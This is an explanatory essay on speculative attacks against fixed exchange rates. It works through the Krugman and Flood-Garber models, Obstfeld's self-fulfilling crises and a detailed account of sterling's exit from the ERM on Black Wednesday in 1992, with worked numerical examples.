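# Speculative attacks on commitments that can be abandoned

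## How a currency promise works and how speculators bet against it

A speculative attack is a sudden rush to sell a currency whose government has promised to hold its value. The sellers expect the government to break the promise, and they profit if it does. The government announces a fixed exchange rate in public and risks money defending it, but everyone who trades the currency knows the government can abandon the rate at any time.

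Promises of this kind have often failed. After the Second World War, the main trading nations tied their currencies to the dollar in the Bretton Woods system, which lasted more than two decades. *International Currency Experience* (Obstfeld 1995) describes its collapse. Britain devalued sterling in 1967, the official and market prices of gold separated in 1968, and France and Germany changed the rates of the franc and the mark in 1969. By March 1973 the dollar was floating.

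### Pegs, reserves and intervention

A peg, or parity, is a government's promise to hold its currency at a stated rate against another currency. The government can largely keep that promise by offering to trade at a fixed price. Under the gold standard, the British and American authorities each exchanged their money for gold at a set price, and these two prices put the pound at $4.86. The course text *International Economic Policy* gives the example of the pound drifting up to $5.00. Anyone with a spare pound could have sold it for $5, bought enough gold at the US Treasury to get the pound back, and kept 14 cents. People would have sold pounds until the rate fell back to $4.86.

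Under a modern peg the central bank trades in foreign currency instead. For example, an invented currency, the florin, might be pegged at 10 to the dollar. When people want to sell more florins than others want to buy, the central bank buys the surplus with dollars. This is called intervention, and the bank's stock of dollars is its foreign reserves. Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, lists other tools the bank can use: trading in government bonds, contracts to deliver foreign currency at a later date, and changes in the reserves that commercial banks must hold. All of these tools have limits. If the government gives up, it exits the peg by devaluing to a new rate (say 11 florins to the dollar) or by letting the currency float, so that the market sets the price.

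Intervention also changes the amount of money in the country. The central bank issues florins in two ways, by lending at home (domestic credit) and by buying foreign currency (reserves), so the money supply equals domestic credit plus reserves. If the bank sells $1 billion from its reserves, it takes 10 billion florins out of circulation. It can put them back by buying domestic bonds, which economists call sterilizing the intervention.

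Lahiri (2014) describes the trilemma: a country can have only two of a controlled exchange rate, an independent monetary policy and free movement of capital. A government that pegs its currency and lets capital move freely, but prints money to cover a budget deficit, is trying to have all three.

### Why doubt about the peg raises interest rates

Suppose that dollar deposits pay 5 percent a year and nobody doubts the florin. Florin deposits must then pay about 5 percent too, or money would move from one to the other. Once people think a devaluation possible, they will hold florins only if the interest makes up for the expected loss. This condition is interest parity. If i is the florin interest rate, f the dollar rate, E₁ today's price of a dollar in florins and E₂ the price that people expect at the end of the period, then

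1 + i = (1 + f) × (E₂ / E₁)

Suppose investors see one chance in five of a devaluation from 10 to 11 florins per dollar within the year. The expected price of a dollar is then 10.2 florins, and the florin interest rate must be about 7.1 percent, which is uncomfortable but bearable. If they see the same chance within a month, one month's interest must cover the 2 percent expected loss, and the annual rate rises to about 29 percent. If the devaluation could come within a day, the annual rate must be far higher still. Obstfeld (1994) reports in *The Logic of Currency Crises* that Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, had raised its overnight lending rate to 500 percent a year by 16 September 1992. That is about 1.4 percent a day, enough to compensate an investor for roughly one chance in seven of a 10 percent devaluation overnight.

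The formula assumes that investors care only about the average return, and it describes their expectations, which may be wrong. According to Obstfeld's figures, a German who rolled over one-month krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 earned −0.12 percent a year in marks, against 9.73 percent on mark deposits. Krona interest fell far short of making up for the currency's fall when the Swedish peg ended, so investors had mostly failed to anticipate it.

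### The short sale and the one-way bet

A speculator who sees a devaluation coming can profit without owning any florins. She sells the currency short, which means she borrows florins and sells them.

She borrows 10 million florins for a month at 8 percent a year and sells them at the peg for $1 million. The central bank has promised to buy florins at that price, so it buys hers if nobody else does. She deposits the dollars at 5 percent. At the end of the month she has $1,004,167 and owes 10,066,667 florins.

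If the peg has held, her dollars buy 10,041,667 florins. After repaying the loan she has lost 25,000 florins, a quarter of one percent of the sum she borrowed. If the government has devalued to 11, the same dollars buy 11,045,833 florins and she keeps about 979,000 after repaying the loan. Her potential gain is about 39 times her potential loss, so the trade is worth making if she thinks the chance of devaluation is better than one in forty. She has little need to worry that the florin will rise, because a government under pressure to devalue isn't going to raise the value of its currency instead. Traders call this a one-way bet. A firm that merely converts its florin deposits into dollars is making the same bet.

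The bet is this cheap only because the florin interest rate is 8 percent. Suppose traders put the chance of devaluation within the month at one in five, and the rate rises to the 29 percent that interest parity requires. The speculator then loses about 201,000 florins if the peg holds and gains about 803,000 if it falls. Weighted by their probabilities, these amounts cancel, so the bet is fair. In an interest-rate defence, a central bank raises short-term rates to make speculation expensive in this way, but everyone else who borrows in florins also pays the higher rate.

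### An attack on a stockpile of gold

The discussion so far has taken the chance of devaluation as given. The earliest formal account of where that chance comes from was about gold. Salant and Henderson (1978), in *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold*, asked what happens when a government tries to hold down the price of a metal by selling from a stockpile.

Gold pays no interest, so people will hold it as an investment only if they expect its price to rise as fast as the interest rate. If the government pegs the price, that gain disappears, so private owners sell their gold to the government and put the proceeds into something that earns a return. The government is then the only supplier to the dentists and jewellers who use gold, and for some time its stock shrinks each year while the price stays fixed.

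Eventually the stock falls to a size at which private owners would willingly hold all of it. If they took it over on that day, the price could start at the pegged level and rise at the rate of interest until it ended demand, just as the last ounce was used. Speculators buy the entire remaining stock on that day, and it can be large. Obstfeld solves a version of the model in which the size of this stock, measured in years of consumption, depends only on the interest rate and on how strongly demand responds to price. If the interest rate is 5 percent and demand falls in proportion as the price rises, the vault still holds twenty years' consumption when speculators empty it.

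Salant and Henderson concluded that the schemes then under discussion for stabilizing metal prices with international buffer stocks seemed destined to fail.

### Why the date of the attack is determinate

Krugman applied the argument to currencies in 1979. A government runs a deficit and covers it by having the central bank print money. The public doesn't want to hold the extra florins at the pegged rate, so it exchanges them for dollars, and the central bank's reserves fall. Krugman observed that in a typical crisis a sudden attack takes the last of the reserves, generally well before gradual losses would have used them up.

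Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified the model in an article of 1984, and an earlier paper, Flood, Garber and Scott (1982), in *Two Notes on Indeterminacy Problems*, gives a version that anyone can solve by hand. The demand for money is

M = βS − α × (rate of change of S)

where S is the price of a dollar in florins. People want more florins when prices are higher (the first term) and fewer when they expect the florin to lose value (the second). Domestic credit grows by a constant amount μ each year.

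Suppose that at the peg of 10 florins per dollar, the public wants to hold 100 billion florins if it expects no depreciation, so β is 10 (counting money in billions). Let α be 20. Domestic credit and reserves each start at 50 billion florins, and the government prints 10 billion a year. Without an attack, the reserves would last five years. Once the peg ends, the price of a dollar rises by one florin a year, which is initially 10 percent a year. At that rate of depreciation, the public wants to hold only 80 billion florins.

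The key price is what a dollar would fetch if speculators bought all the remaining reserves today and the florin floated. Flood and Garber named this the shadow exchange rate. In this example it equals 2 plus one-tenth of domestic credit.

| Year | Domestic credit (billion florins) | Reserves (billion florins) | Shadow rate (florins per dollar) | Result for someone who buys dollars at 10 in an attack |
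|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 7 | loses 30 percent |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 8 | loses 20 percent |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 9 | loses 10 percent |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 10 | breaks even |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 11 | gains 10 percent |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 12 | gains 20 percent if she bought just before |

The attack comes in year 3, as reasoning backwards from year 5 shows. If everybody waits until year 5, the dollar jumps from 10 florins to 12 in an instant. Everybody can foresee the jump, so everybody will want to buy dollars the day before. But if they all do that, the reserves run out and the jump comes that day, which makes it profitable to buy a day earlier still. The same reasoning applies in year 4, when the dollar would jump from 10 to 11, and it keeps applying back to year 3, when there would be no jump. An attack in year 2 would leave so few florins in circulation that the dollar would fall to 9, and the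 buyers would lose money.

So the attack comes at the end of year 3, when the reserves still stand at 20 billion, and exhausts them at once. The public's demand for florins drops by exactly that amount when people start to expect depreciation, so the exchange rate doesn't move that day. In general, the attack comes at R₀/μ − α/β, where R₀ is the initial level of reserves, and the reserves left at that point are αμ/β. The date is quite sensitive to the deficit. If the government prints 20 billion a year instead of 10, the peg lasts six months.

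Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, restated the argument in a way that matters for later disputes. He considered a moment like year 4 of the florin example on its own, ignoring how the currency got there. Reserves are 10 billion. If people expect the peg to last, they hold their 100 billion florins and it lasts for now, but if they expect it to fail, they try to sell 20 billion and it fails. A range of conditions in which both outcomes are possible is called a crisis zone, and whether a peg survives there seems to depend on opinion. The 1979 model rules this out because everyone knows that the peg will eventually end, so the attack comes as soon as it can succeed, on the first day in the zone.

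The exact date of the attack depends on simplifying assumptions. Obstfeld notes that Flood and Garber also solved a version with random credit growth, in which nobody knows the date in advance, interest rates rise gradually as reserves fall, and the currency drops suddenly on the day of the collapse. A more serious problem is that Flood and colleagues, in the 1982 paper, found a single date only by assuming that the floating rate would follow deficits and money growth. If people expect a bubble after the exit, in which the dollar rises because everyone expects it to rise, the attack comes sooner. If the expected bubble is large enough, an attack can come even when the government prints no money.

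### What a government can do besides run out

Economists call this the first-generation model. It fits a government that prints money regardless of the consequences and defends its currency until its foreign reserves run out. Few governments with access to world capital markets behave this way.

In the standard model, the exchange rate stays steady on the day of the attack because the money supply shrinks from 100 to 80 billion florins. Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995) point out in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes* that central banks usually prevent this shrinkage by sterilizing, which means replacing the florins they take in. They judged the model unable to offer guidance on then-recent attacks such as the one on the Mexican peso in December 1994.

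The larger problem is the assumption that reserves are fixed. A central bank can add to them by borrowing, or by selling some of its domestic bonds, which brings in foreign currency as investors buy them. Obstfeld (1984), in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises*, saw no reason in principle why a central bank couldn't borrow indefinitely to support its currency, provided the government raised the taxes to service the debt.

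That paper, published as an article in 1986, was the first step towards a theory of attacks that need not have happened. Obstfeld kept a lower limit on reserves for the sake of argument but removed the deficit. In his model, domestic credit fluctuates around a constant level, never by enough to exhaust the reserves, so the peg can last forever. He asked whether anyone would still attack it.

Whether speculators gain from an attack depends on what people expect the government to do afterwards. Suppose that in the florin example credit stands at 85 billion, reserves at 15 billion, and the government prints nothing. If speculators took the reserves and policy stayed the same, only 85 billion florins would be left, and the dollars they had bought for 10 florins each would fall to 8.5. Nobody would join such an attack, even if he thought everybody else would. But suppose that, with the same budget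 and reserves, people believe the government would print 10 billion florins a year once it had lost its reserves. Then the dollar would rise to 10.5 after the attack, and anyone still holding florins would lose, so each speculator wants to attack if the others do.

Obstfeld let a lottery decide whether people run on the currency in any given period and showed that a range of probabilities is consistent with rational behaviour. Florin interest rates exceed foreign ones whenever a run in the next period is possible, even if the run never comes. He compared a run on a currency to a run on a bank. In the standard theory, a bank fails if, and only if, its depositors run, whereas a currency run causes a lasting fall in the currency's value only if the government responds with inflation.

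The weak point is that Obstfeld simply assumed that response. He suggested that a government cut off from foreign credit might need inflation to pay its bills, and he pointed to Argentina and Chile, but he granted that his one-way story didn't adequately describe their experience. By 1994 he thought the main thing still missing was an explanation of why a government would choose to give in.

Sweden tied the krona to a basket of European currencies in May 1991. Its reserves were flat or rising slightly until early June 1992, rather than draining away as in Krugman's model. When speculators attacked in late summer, the Riksbank borrowed reserves, raised its overnight rate to 500 percent and kept the peg. They attacked again two months later. The Riksbank raised rates only modestly, sold foreign currency worth more than 160 billion kronor in six days, and floated the krona on 19 November. Obstfeld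 calls those losses a symptom of the collapse and not its cause. The government could have defended the peg as it had in September, but chose not to. Unemployment, which had averaged 2.4 percent from 1982 to 1991, was rising toward 5.3 percent, and the banks were too weak to withstand high interest rates. Other European countries had already left their pegs, so keeping Sweden's would no longer do much to show that it was fit to join the European Community.

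According to *The Mirage of Fixed Exchange Rates* (1995), the monetary authorities of industrial countries have ample resources to defeat virtually any private attack, but if markets doubt that the authorities will use those resources, the defence can badly harm the wider economy.

Speculators need different information to bet against a government that cannot keep its currency promise than against one that prefers not to, even though the two look much the same on the day of the exit. If the government cannot keep the promise, speculators can work out the date of the exit from its reserves, its deficit and the public's demand for money. If it can keep the promise but may choose not to, they have to guess how much unemployment and how many bank failures it will tolerate before it accepts the loss of credibility that comes with leaving. They also have to guess what other speculators are about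 to do, because an attack drives up interest rates and makes staying more painful.

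## Sterling's exit from the Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992

Traders had to make this guess about Britain in 1992. The British government had joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), a system of adjustable pegs among European currencies, on 8 October 1990. It promised to keep the pound within 6 percent of 2.95 German marks, which put the floor at about 2.78 marks, and it kept that promise for less than two years.

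Britain joined the ERM mainly to bring down inflation. According to Naef (2022), in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, the government wanted an outside discipline on prices, much as the gold standard had once provided, and had little enthusiasm for European integration. The prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had vetoed membership in November 1985 against the advice of her chancellor, her foreign secretary and the governor of the Bank of England. Shortly before, a group of wary Treasury officials had sent the chancellor a paper on how to cope with pressure on sterling inside the ERM. They warned that under pressure intervention "would be of very limited use", according to *Treasury documents reveal warnings on UK exchange rate mishaps* (2023), a retrospective from OMFIF, a central-banking think tank.

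### Which exits the rules allowed

The ERM began in 1979. Most of the original members had to keep their currencies within 2.25 percent of agreed central rates. The band was 6 percent for Italy until January 1990, and for Britain and some other later entrants. When two currencies reached the limit of their band, both central banks had to intervene. *Imported or Home Grown* (Eichengreen and Naef, 2020) explains that the other members in practice adjusted their interest rates to Germany's because the mark was the strongest currency.

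Everyone knew that members could change the central rates. *The Unstable EMS* (Eichengreen and Wyplosz, 1993) counts eleven such realignments between 1979 and January 1987. A member that wanted to devalue needed all the others to agree to the change and its size. Officials usually met on Saturday and ministers on Sunday, and they announced the new rates before trading began on Monday. Many members had capital controls, which limited how much money speculators could move abroad while governments negotiated.

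Devaluing was legal but embarrassing. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor and one of the system's founders, considered the embarrassment useful. At a meeting with the Bundesbank, the German central bank, he said that governments hate having to announce at nine on a Monday morning that they have devalued, and he called this the most important incentive to economic discipline (Bundesbank transcript, *EMS*, 1978). This embarrassment is an example of an exit cost, the fixed loss of credibility or political standing that a government suffers when it abandons its promise.

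By 1992 realignment had become much harder. The members had stopped devaluing after January 1987, apart from a technical change to the lira's band in 1990, and most had removed their capital controls as part of the European single market. Any talk of a realignment could now send money out of the currency concerned before ministers met. Eichengreen and Wyplosz describe the old arrangement as an escape clause. In theory a government can use one without losing credibility if the event that triggers it is exceptional, outsiders can verify it, and the government did not cause it. The members gave up the clause in the hope that a fixed rate would be more credible without it.

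A member could also leave the system. None had done so before 1992, but countries had left an earlier European arrangement, the "Snake". Schmidt reminded the Bundesbank that Italy, Britain and France had all left it long before they exhausted their credit. A British government needed every other member's agreement to devalue by 7 percent, but it could decide to leave on its own in an afternoon.

### The Emminger letter

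The ERM's founding agreement promised members foreign support "unlimited in amount". The Bundesbank could create marks without limit, so if it had been willing to buy every pound offered, speculators could not have exhausted the defence. But each purchase would have put new marks into circulation, and the Bundesbank had a legal duty to control German inflation.

Otmar Emminger, the Bundesbank's president, wrote to Schmidt about this danger on 16 November 1978, shortly before the system began. His letter, archived under the same title as the transcript, the Bundesbank's *EMS* (1978), covers what would happen if large interventions threatened German price stability. The Bundesbank assumed that the government would then protect it by changing the parities or, if necessary, by releasing it at least temporarily from its duty to intervene. Emminger asked Schmidt to confirm this.

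Schmidt came to the Bundesbank's council two weeks later. He agreed with the substance of the request but refused to put it in writing. If the letter appeared in a French or Italian newspaper the next day, he said, the press would accuse its own government of having accepted a dodgy promise from the Germans. He quoted the Latin maxim that nobody is obliged to do more than he can, and added that each party decides for itself what it can do. Emminger replied that he would treat this as a statement by the government to the Bundesbank.

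The release from intervention depended on what Schmidt said aloud. Eichengreen and Naef describe the understanding as an exchange of letters between Emminger and the finance minister, but the minister's telex dealt with the legal basis of the system and the Bundesbank's autonomy. Helmut Schlesinger, who was the Bundesbank's president by 1992, was one of the council members who heard Schmidt. He argued at the meeting that once support for a country passed ten or twelve billion marks, the Bundesbank could no longer continue and that country's exchange rate would have to change.

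It is unclear how much traders knew about this understanding in September 1992. The German archive released the documents only in 2008, although economists were discussing the letter in print by 1993. Emminger told the council that a report by a European monetary committee already mentioned temporarily ceasing to defend a currency's limits in an emergency, so officials in other countries had some warning. Even without the letter, traders could learn a good deal by watching how the Bundesbank treated a weak currency.

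### German reunification and the British recession

After East and West Germany reunited in 1990, the federal government borrowed heavily to support incomes and rebuild infrastructure in the east. The Bundesbank feared that this spending would cause inflation and raised its discount rate, one of its main lending rates, from 6 percent at the end of 1989 to 8 percent at the end of 1991 and 8.75 percent in July 1992. Money could by then move freely within Europe, so the other ERM members had to offer high interest rates too or let their currencies weaken.

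The usual remedy would have been to revalue the mark. The surge in German spending required German goods to become more expensive relative to those of other countries, and a stronger mark could have raised their relative price overnight. With fixed exchange rates, wages and prices in the other countries had to fall relative to German ones, which is slow and tends to raise unemployment. Reunification also met the conditions for an escape clause, because it was exceptional and plain to everyone, and neither Britain nor France had caused it. The Bundesbank argued that the members could realign in response without undermining confidence in the system, but the members kept the existing rates.

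Britain was in recession and wanted lower interest rates, while the peg required high ones. Most British mortgages had variable rates, so any increase soon raised homeowners' monthly payments. Naef notes that home ownership was a central promise of the governing Conservative party. The American recession made things worse. As the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, investors moved money from dollars into marks, and the dollar fell by nearly 20 percent against the mark between July 1991 and September 1992. Because the pound was tied to the mark, it also rose against the dollar, which hurt British exporters.

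Many people thought that Britain had joined at too high a rate. Eichengreen and Wyplosz's evidence on this is mixed. British costs had risen relative to those of other countries, but most of the rise came before October 1990, and labour costs were improving afterwards. However, a country can have competitive prices and still need lower interest rates than its peg allows.

Britain also had less reason than some of its partners to put up with this. The Maastricht treaty of February 1992 set out a path to a single European currency and required countries to keep their exchange rates stable for two years before joining. The French government badly wanted monetary union, while Britain had negotiated the right to stay out.

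### From the Danish vote to the eve of the crisis

On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht treaty, a result that opinion polls had not predicted. The French government then called its own referendum for 20 September, and polls suggested it would be very close. If the single currency never came, governments would have less reason to bear high interest rates for its sake.

Eichengreen and Naef built an index of the market pressure on each currency. They used confidential Bank of England records of the interventions that central banks reported to one another every day. The index rises when a currency falls, when its interest rate rises relative to Germany's, and when its central bank spends reserves. The Italian lira came under heavy pressure after the Danish vote, but sterling didn't.

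In July sterling fell to its lowest rate against the mark since the general election in April. According to press reports, the Bank of England spent at least $1.3 billion to support it in August, and in the first week of September the government borrowed $14.5 billion in foreign currency for further intervention. The pound then recovered briefly.

European finance ministers and central bankers met in Bath on 4 and 5 September. Norman Lamont, the British chancellor, repeatedly pressed Schlesinger to cut German interest rates. Schlesinger conceded only that he saw no immediate need to raise them. Lamont then told reporters that Germany had firmly promised not to raise rates. At a meeting in Basel on 8 September, the governor of the Bank of France proposed to reaffirm what had been agreed in Bath. Schlesinger said that the Bundesbank had not been, and could not be, a party to any such agreement.

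That week speculators turned on the lira. Germany had already spent over $4 billion supporting it on 3 and 4 September. On Saturday 12 September the German government and the Bundesbank agreed that the Bundesbank would buy no more lire, invoking the understanding of 1978. Carlo Ciampi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, was shocked. The next day Italy devalued by 7 percent, but Britain and the other members refused to follow. Governments avoided the usual committee meeting because they feared pressure to devalue too. In return for the Italian devaluation, the Bundesbank cut its discount rate by half a percentage point and another key rate by a quarter point, which traders considered too little.

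On Monday 14 September, the Bank of England's dealers wrote that the market regarded sterling as the next candidate for devaluation. On Tuesday the prime minister's office put the chance of a realignment at "zero". The pound fell by 1.16 percent that day, and the Bank spent $788 million to support it.

### Schlesinger's remarks

On Tuesday Schlesinger gave an interview to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* and the *Wall Street Journal*. He said a more comprehensive realignment would have been more effective and that he couldn't rule out further pressure on currencies. *Handelsblatt* sent a summary to the news agencies before he had approved the text, and traders had it on their screens by eight in the evening. The Bank of England contacted the Bundesbank, which replied that the story was unauthorised. The pound fell below its ERM floor before London reopened.

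The remarks were hard to dismiss because they came from the Bundesbank, the one central bank able to support the pound without limit. Eichengreen and Naef think they made investors doubt that it would do so. The timing supports this explanation. Britain's pressure index was 2.5 on Tuesday, lower than on 25 August, and rose to 49.7 on Wednesday. No other European currency had a worse day between 1986 and 1995.

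The size of that jump is less informative than it looks, because the index counts money spent on intervention and most of Wednesday's figure came from the Bank of England's purchases of sterling. If the government had left the ERM early that morning, the index would have risen much less.

Naef also estimated what would have happened without the interview. He used a statistical model that predicts pressure on sterling from interest rates, the dollar and pressure on other currencies, leaving out the actual British figures after 15 September. The model predicted considerable pressure but nothing close to an exit. He cautiously concludes that only Schlesinger's remarks would have driven Britain out at that point. The model does not support such a strong conclusion. Naef fitted it to months in which Britain's index had never shown a run, so it was unlikely to predict one. It also cannot show whether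 other news, such as a French vote against the treaty, would have had the same effect a week later.

Schlesinger later wrote that he regretted his part in worsening sterling's position, though he said he couldn't assess its effect. He added that the fund manager George Soros had already bet on a fall in the pound.

### How the Soros fund built its position

Soros met Schlesinger in Basel on 8 September, and Naef reports that the conversation convinced Soros that the lira and the pound would soon fall.

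By then the fund was already betting against sterling. ForexLive's *Trading inspiration go for the jugular* (2014) repeats the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's account that Soros's colleague Stanley Druckenmiller said their $1.5 billion bet was about to pay off and suggested adding to it. Soros told him to go for the jugular, and they raised it to $10 billion. The popular site Boss Hunting dates the increase to the morning of 15 September, which would be before the reports of Schlesinger's interview. It also quotes Soros as saying the position was worth almost $10 billion by the day of the crisis and he planned to sell more. When Lamont announced that he would borrow nearly $15 billion to defend the pound, Soros and his colleagues were amused, because that was about how much they wanted to sell.

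These accounts come second hand from people who profited, so the details may be unreliable, but the sums are plausible. A $10 billion position gains $1 billion if the pound falls by 10 percent, and IFR's *The pound my part in its downfall*, a trader's memoir, puts the fund's gain at over $1 billion.

It made sense to enlarge the short position in sterling because the potential loss was small compared with the potential gain. The pound was already close to its floor, and the government was struggling to hold it there.

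Soros did not break the peg alone. Even if his fund had sold its entire position to the Bank of England on 16 September, the sale would have been less than half of the sterling the Bank bought that day. Global foreign exchange trading had reached about $880 billion a day, and many banks and companies had the same reasons to sell.

### 16 September, hour by hour

Naef reconstructed the day from the dealers' reports and from a note that William Allen, who ran the Bank's interventions, wrote from memory four days later. The pound began the day below its floor, so the ERM's rules required the Bank to buy it.

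The Bank bought £325 million between 8:00 and 8:30 a.m. It usually intervened in secret, but this time it let the market see, and it soon bought another £300 million openly. The dealers recorded momentary success. By 9:00 the Bank had spent over £1 billion, about 8 percent of the day's total.

The Bank normally announced interest rate changes at 9:45, but it made no announcement then, apparently because the government was still debating whether to impose higher mortgage payments on voters. Traders noticed the hesitation and kept selling. At 11:00 the government raised the official rate from 10 to 12 percent, with little effect. At 2:15 it announced a second rise, to 15 percent, which would start the next day. Sales slowed, but the pound stayed at its floor.

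An interest rate of 15 percent a year is about 0.04 percent a day. A trader who expected the pound to lose 10 percent on exit would have found it worthwhile to hold her bet against the pound overnight if she put the chance of exit by the next day above about one in 240. The interest she earned on her marks reduced the cost of the bet further. Sweden's central bank was charging 500 percent a year that day.

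Some traders took the second rise as a sign that the defence was about to end. The trader who wrote the IFR memoir worked at Morgan Stanley and was buying futures that would gain value if British interest rates fell. When the government announced 15 percent, he and his colleagues bought more. They thought Lamont no longer wanted to defend the pound at any cost and that a country in recession wouldn't keep such a rate for long.

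Meanwhile the Bank of England had advised the government to leave the ERM. John Major, the prime minister, kept to his planned appointments to give an impression of normality. British officials asked the other members to suspend the whole system temporarily, so that Britain wouldn't have to leave alone. The French needed the ERM to survive until their vote four days later. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, tried to reach Schlesinger and couldn't.

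The Bundesbank helped by buying £100 million of sterling and the Bank of France by buying £50 million, both with British money. They did not tell the press whose money it was, so the purchases looked like a sign of foreign confidence. Leigh-Pemberton later complained to Schlesinger that the Bundesbank had made clear it would not buy pounds on its own account. Naef finds that the Bundesbank never supported sterling beyond what the ERM's rules required.

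At 4:00 the Bank told other central banks that Britain was leaving the ERM temporarily, though it never rejoined. Lamont announced the exit to the public at 7:30 and cancelled the second interest rate rise before it took effect. Italy left later that night.

### What the defence cost

The Bank of England sold about $22 billion of foreign currency on 16 September. It received pounds in exchange, so its loss depended on how far those pounds then fell, as The Independent explained that week. If the Bank bought £1 billion for 2.78 billion marks and the pound then fell by 10 percent, those pounds would be worth about 2.5 billion marks, a loss of roughly 280 million marks. If the peg holds, a central bank can resell the currency it bought without a loss, as the Bank of France did with its francs within weeks.

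For years, the government refused to publish a figure for the cost of defending sterling. When a member of parliament asked about the cost in March 1994, a Treasury minister answered that no unambiguous estimate was possible, because it depended on when Britain rebuilt its reserves and at what exchange rates (Hansard, 1994).

The Treasury had been making estimates of the cost, and released them in February 2005 after freedom of information requests. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) puts the cost at £3.3 billion, measured at February 1994. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* explains that officials compared what the reserves were worth on later dates with what they would have been worth if the Bank had not intervened on Black Wednesday or in the run-up to it.

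The estimated cost depends on the dates covered. Another paper, HM Treasury's *The cost of intervention* (2005), gives $4.19 billion for August 1992 to April 1993, compared with a main estimate of about $4.9 billion. Central Banking's *Treasury papers reveal Black Wednesday losses* reports that the documents also mention £800 million of reserves lost between April and September. Adding this to the £3.3 billion gives just over £4 billion, close to the figure in a headline of the time, The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn*.

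The Herald reports from the Treasury papers that the Bank sold almost $40 billion during August and September, including the $22 billion it sold in a single day. At about $1.80 to the pound, the total is £22 billion, and a 15 percent fall in the pound would produce a loss of £3.3 billion on that amount. This rough calculation matches the Treasury's estimate. The $40 billion is harder to reconcile with Naef's finding that pressure on sterling was low until the last few days, because it implies that the Bank sold some $18 billion on other dates.

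The Herald also reports that these sales took Britain's reserves from $18 billion to minus $16 billion, meaning that Britain owed $16 billion more foreign currency than it held. Official figures published at the time showed a loss of only $2 billion. In Krugman's 1979 model, a peg collapses when reserves reach zero, but Britain went on borrowing and selling well beyond that point. The government stopped when it decided the defence was no longer worth the cost. The Treasury papers suggest that ministers would have done better to leave as soon as the crisis broke, according to The Independent.

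### What followed

Soros told Fortune (2016) that the devaluation came to 15 percent. The government soon began to cut interest rates, and by late January 1993 the official rate was 6 percent, half its level on the afternoon of the crisis. Eichengreen and Wyplosz stress that nothing else obvious had changed. Britain still had the same government, the same chancellor and much the same economy. They take this as evidence that the attack caused the policy change that speculators had bet on. Their claim is part of a wider dispute over whether the crisis was self-fulfilling.

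Without the peg, the government needed another way to show that it would control inflation. In October 1992 Lamont announced an inflation target of 1 to 4 percent, and Britain has targeted inflation ever since. The Bank of England almost entirely stopped intervening in currency markets.

The economy recovered, and UnHerd credits the weaker pound with helping to end the recession and start a period of above-average growth that lasted until 2008. The devaluation can hardly explain fifteen years of growth, but Britain was in recession and needed lower interest rates and cheaper exports. A Treasury letter in the released papers, *The Exchange Rate* (HM Treasury, 2005), already described the devaluation as a blessing in disguise, while discussing how and when Britain might rejoin the mechanism.

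Alan Budd, the Treasury's chief economic adviser in 1992, argues in *Black Wednesday* that ERM membership was a necessary precondition for the successful monetary arrangements that came later. If he is right, joining had a lasting benefit as well as costs, even though Britain abandoned the peg.

The Conservative party suffered most of the political damage. In a day, it lost its reputation for managing the economy well. Lamont left the Treasury in May 1993. He later pointed out that the opposition Labour party had supported ERM membership just as strongly, but this did little to help the Conservatives. They lost the 1997 election heavily, and in 2005 The Independent judged that they were still struggling to recover from 16 September 1992.

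## When the cost of staying depends on what others expect

The British government left the ERM once it judged that staying would cost more than leaving, and part of the cost of staying arose because traders expected it to leave. Economists call models of this choice second-generation models. In these models, the government can borrow all the reserves it needs.

Krugman reduced these models to a single comparison in his 1996 paper. He doubted some of the conclusions others had drawn from them, but his version shows how they work with very little algebra.

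### Staying against leaving

The government would gain from a cheaper currency, which could bring more jobs or a lighter debt. Holding the peg also gets more expensive as people come to expect a devaluation. But the government has staked its reputation on the peg and will suffer if it breaks its word.

Let g, the gap, be the distance between the promised rate and the rate the government would choose if it had promised nothing. If it has pegged the florin at 10 to the dollar and would rather have 10.7, the gap is about 7 percent. Krugman's comparison is then

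cost of staying = (a × g + b × expected devaluation)²

cost of leaving = C

The number a measures how much the gap hurts, and b measures how much the expectation of a devaluation hurts. The exit cost, C, is the same for a small devaluation as for a large one, so a government that leaves may as well go straight to the rate it prefers. Krugman assumes that nobody then expects a further change, so the government's total loss from leaving is C.

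In an appendix he derives the formula from a model in which the government cares only about output. An overpriced currency lowers output by making the country's goods expensive, and an expected devaluation lowers it further by raising interest rates. If a is 1, a gap of 7 percent leaves output 7 percent below the government's target. Because the shortfall is squared, 14 percent is four times as bad as 7 percent. An exit cost C of 0.01 is as bad as a 10 percent shortfall in output, because 0.1 squared is 0.01.

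### The crisis zone

Suppose that a and b are both 1, C is 0.01 and the gap is 7 percent.

The same government in the same economy may stay or leave depending on what people expect. If everyone trusts the peg, the expected devaluation is zero and staying costs 0.07², or 0.0049. That is less than 0.01, so the government stays, as expected. If everyone expects the government to leave, they expect a devaluation of 7 percent, the whole gap. Staying then costs (0.07 + 0.07)², or 0.0196. That is more than 0.01, so the government leaves, and the expectation is again correct.

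The same reasoning gives two thresholds for any values of a, b and C. When people trust the peg, the government leaves only if (a × g)² exceeds C, which means that

g > √C / a

When people fully expect a devaluation, it leaves if ((a + b) × g)² exceeds C, which means that

g > √C / (a + b)

In the example, these thresholds are 10 percent and 5 percent. The crisis zone lies between them, where the promise survives if people expect it to and fails if they don't. An exit from inside the zone is a self-fulfilling crisis, since it happens only because people expected it. It also leaves the government worse off than if people had trusted the peg. At a gap of 7 percent, the government's loss from leaving is 0.01, about twice the 0.0049 loss from keeping a trusted peg.

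| Gap | Cost of staying if trusted | Cost of staying if exit is expected | Result if C is 0.01 | Result if C is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.0036 | stays | stays |
| 7% | 0.0049 | 0.0196 | depends on expectations | stays |
| 12% | 0.0144 | 0.0576 | leaves | depends on expectations |
| 18% | 0.0324 | 0.1296 | leaves | depends on expectations |
| 22% | 0.0484 | 0.1936 | leaves | leaves |

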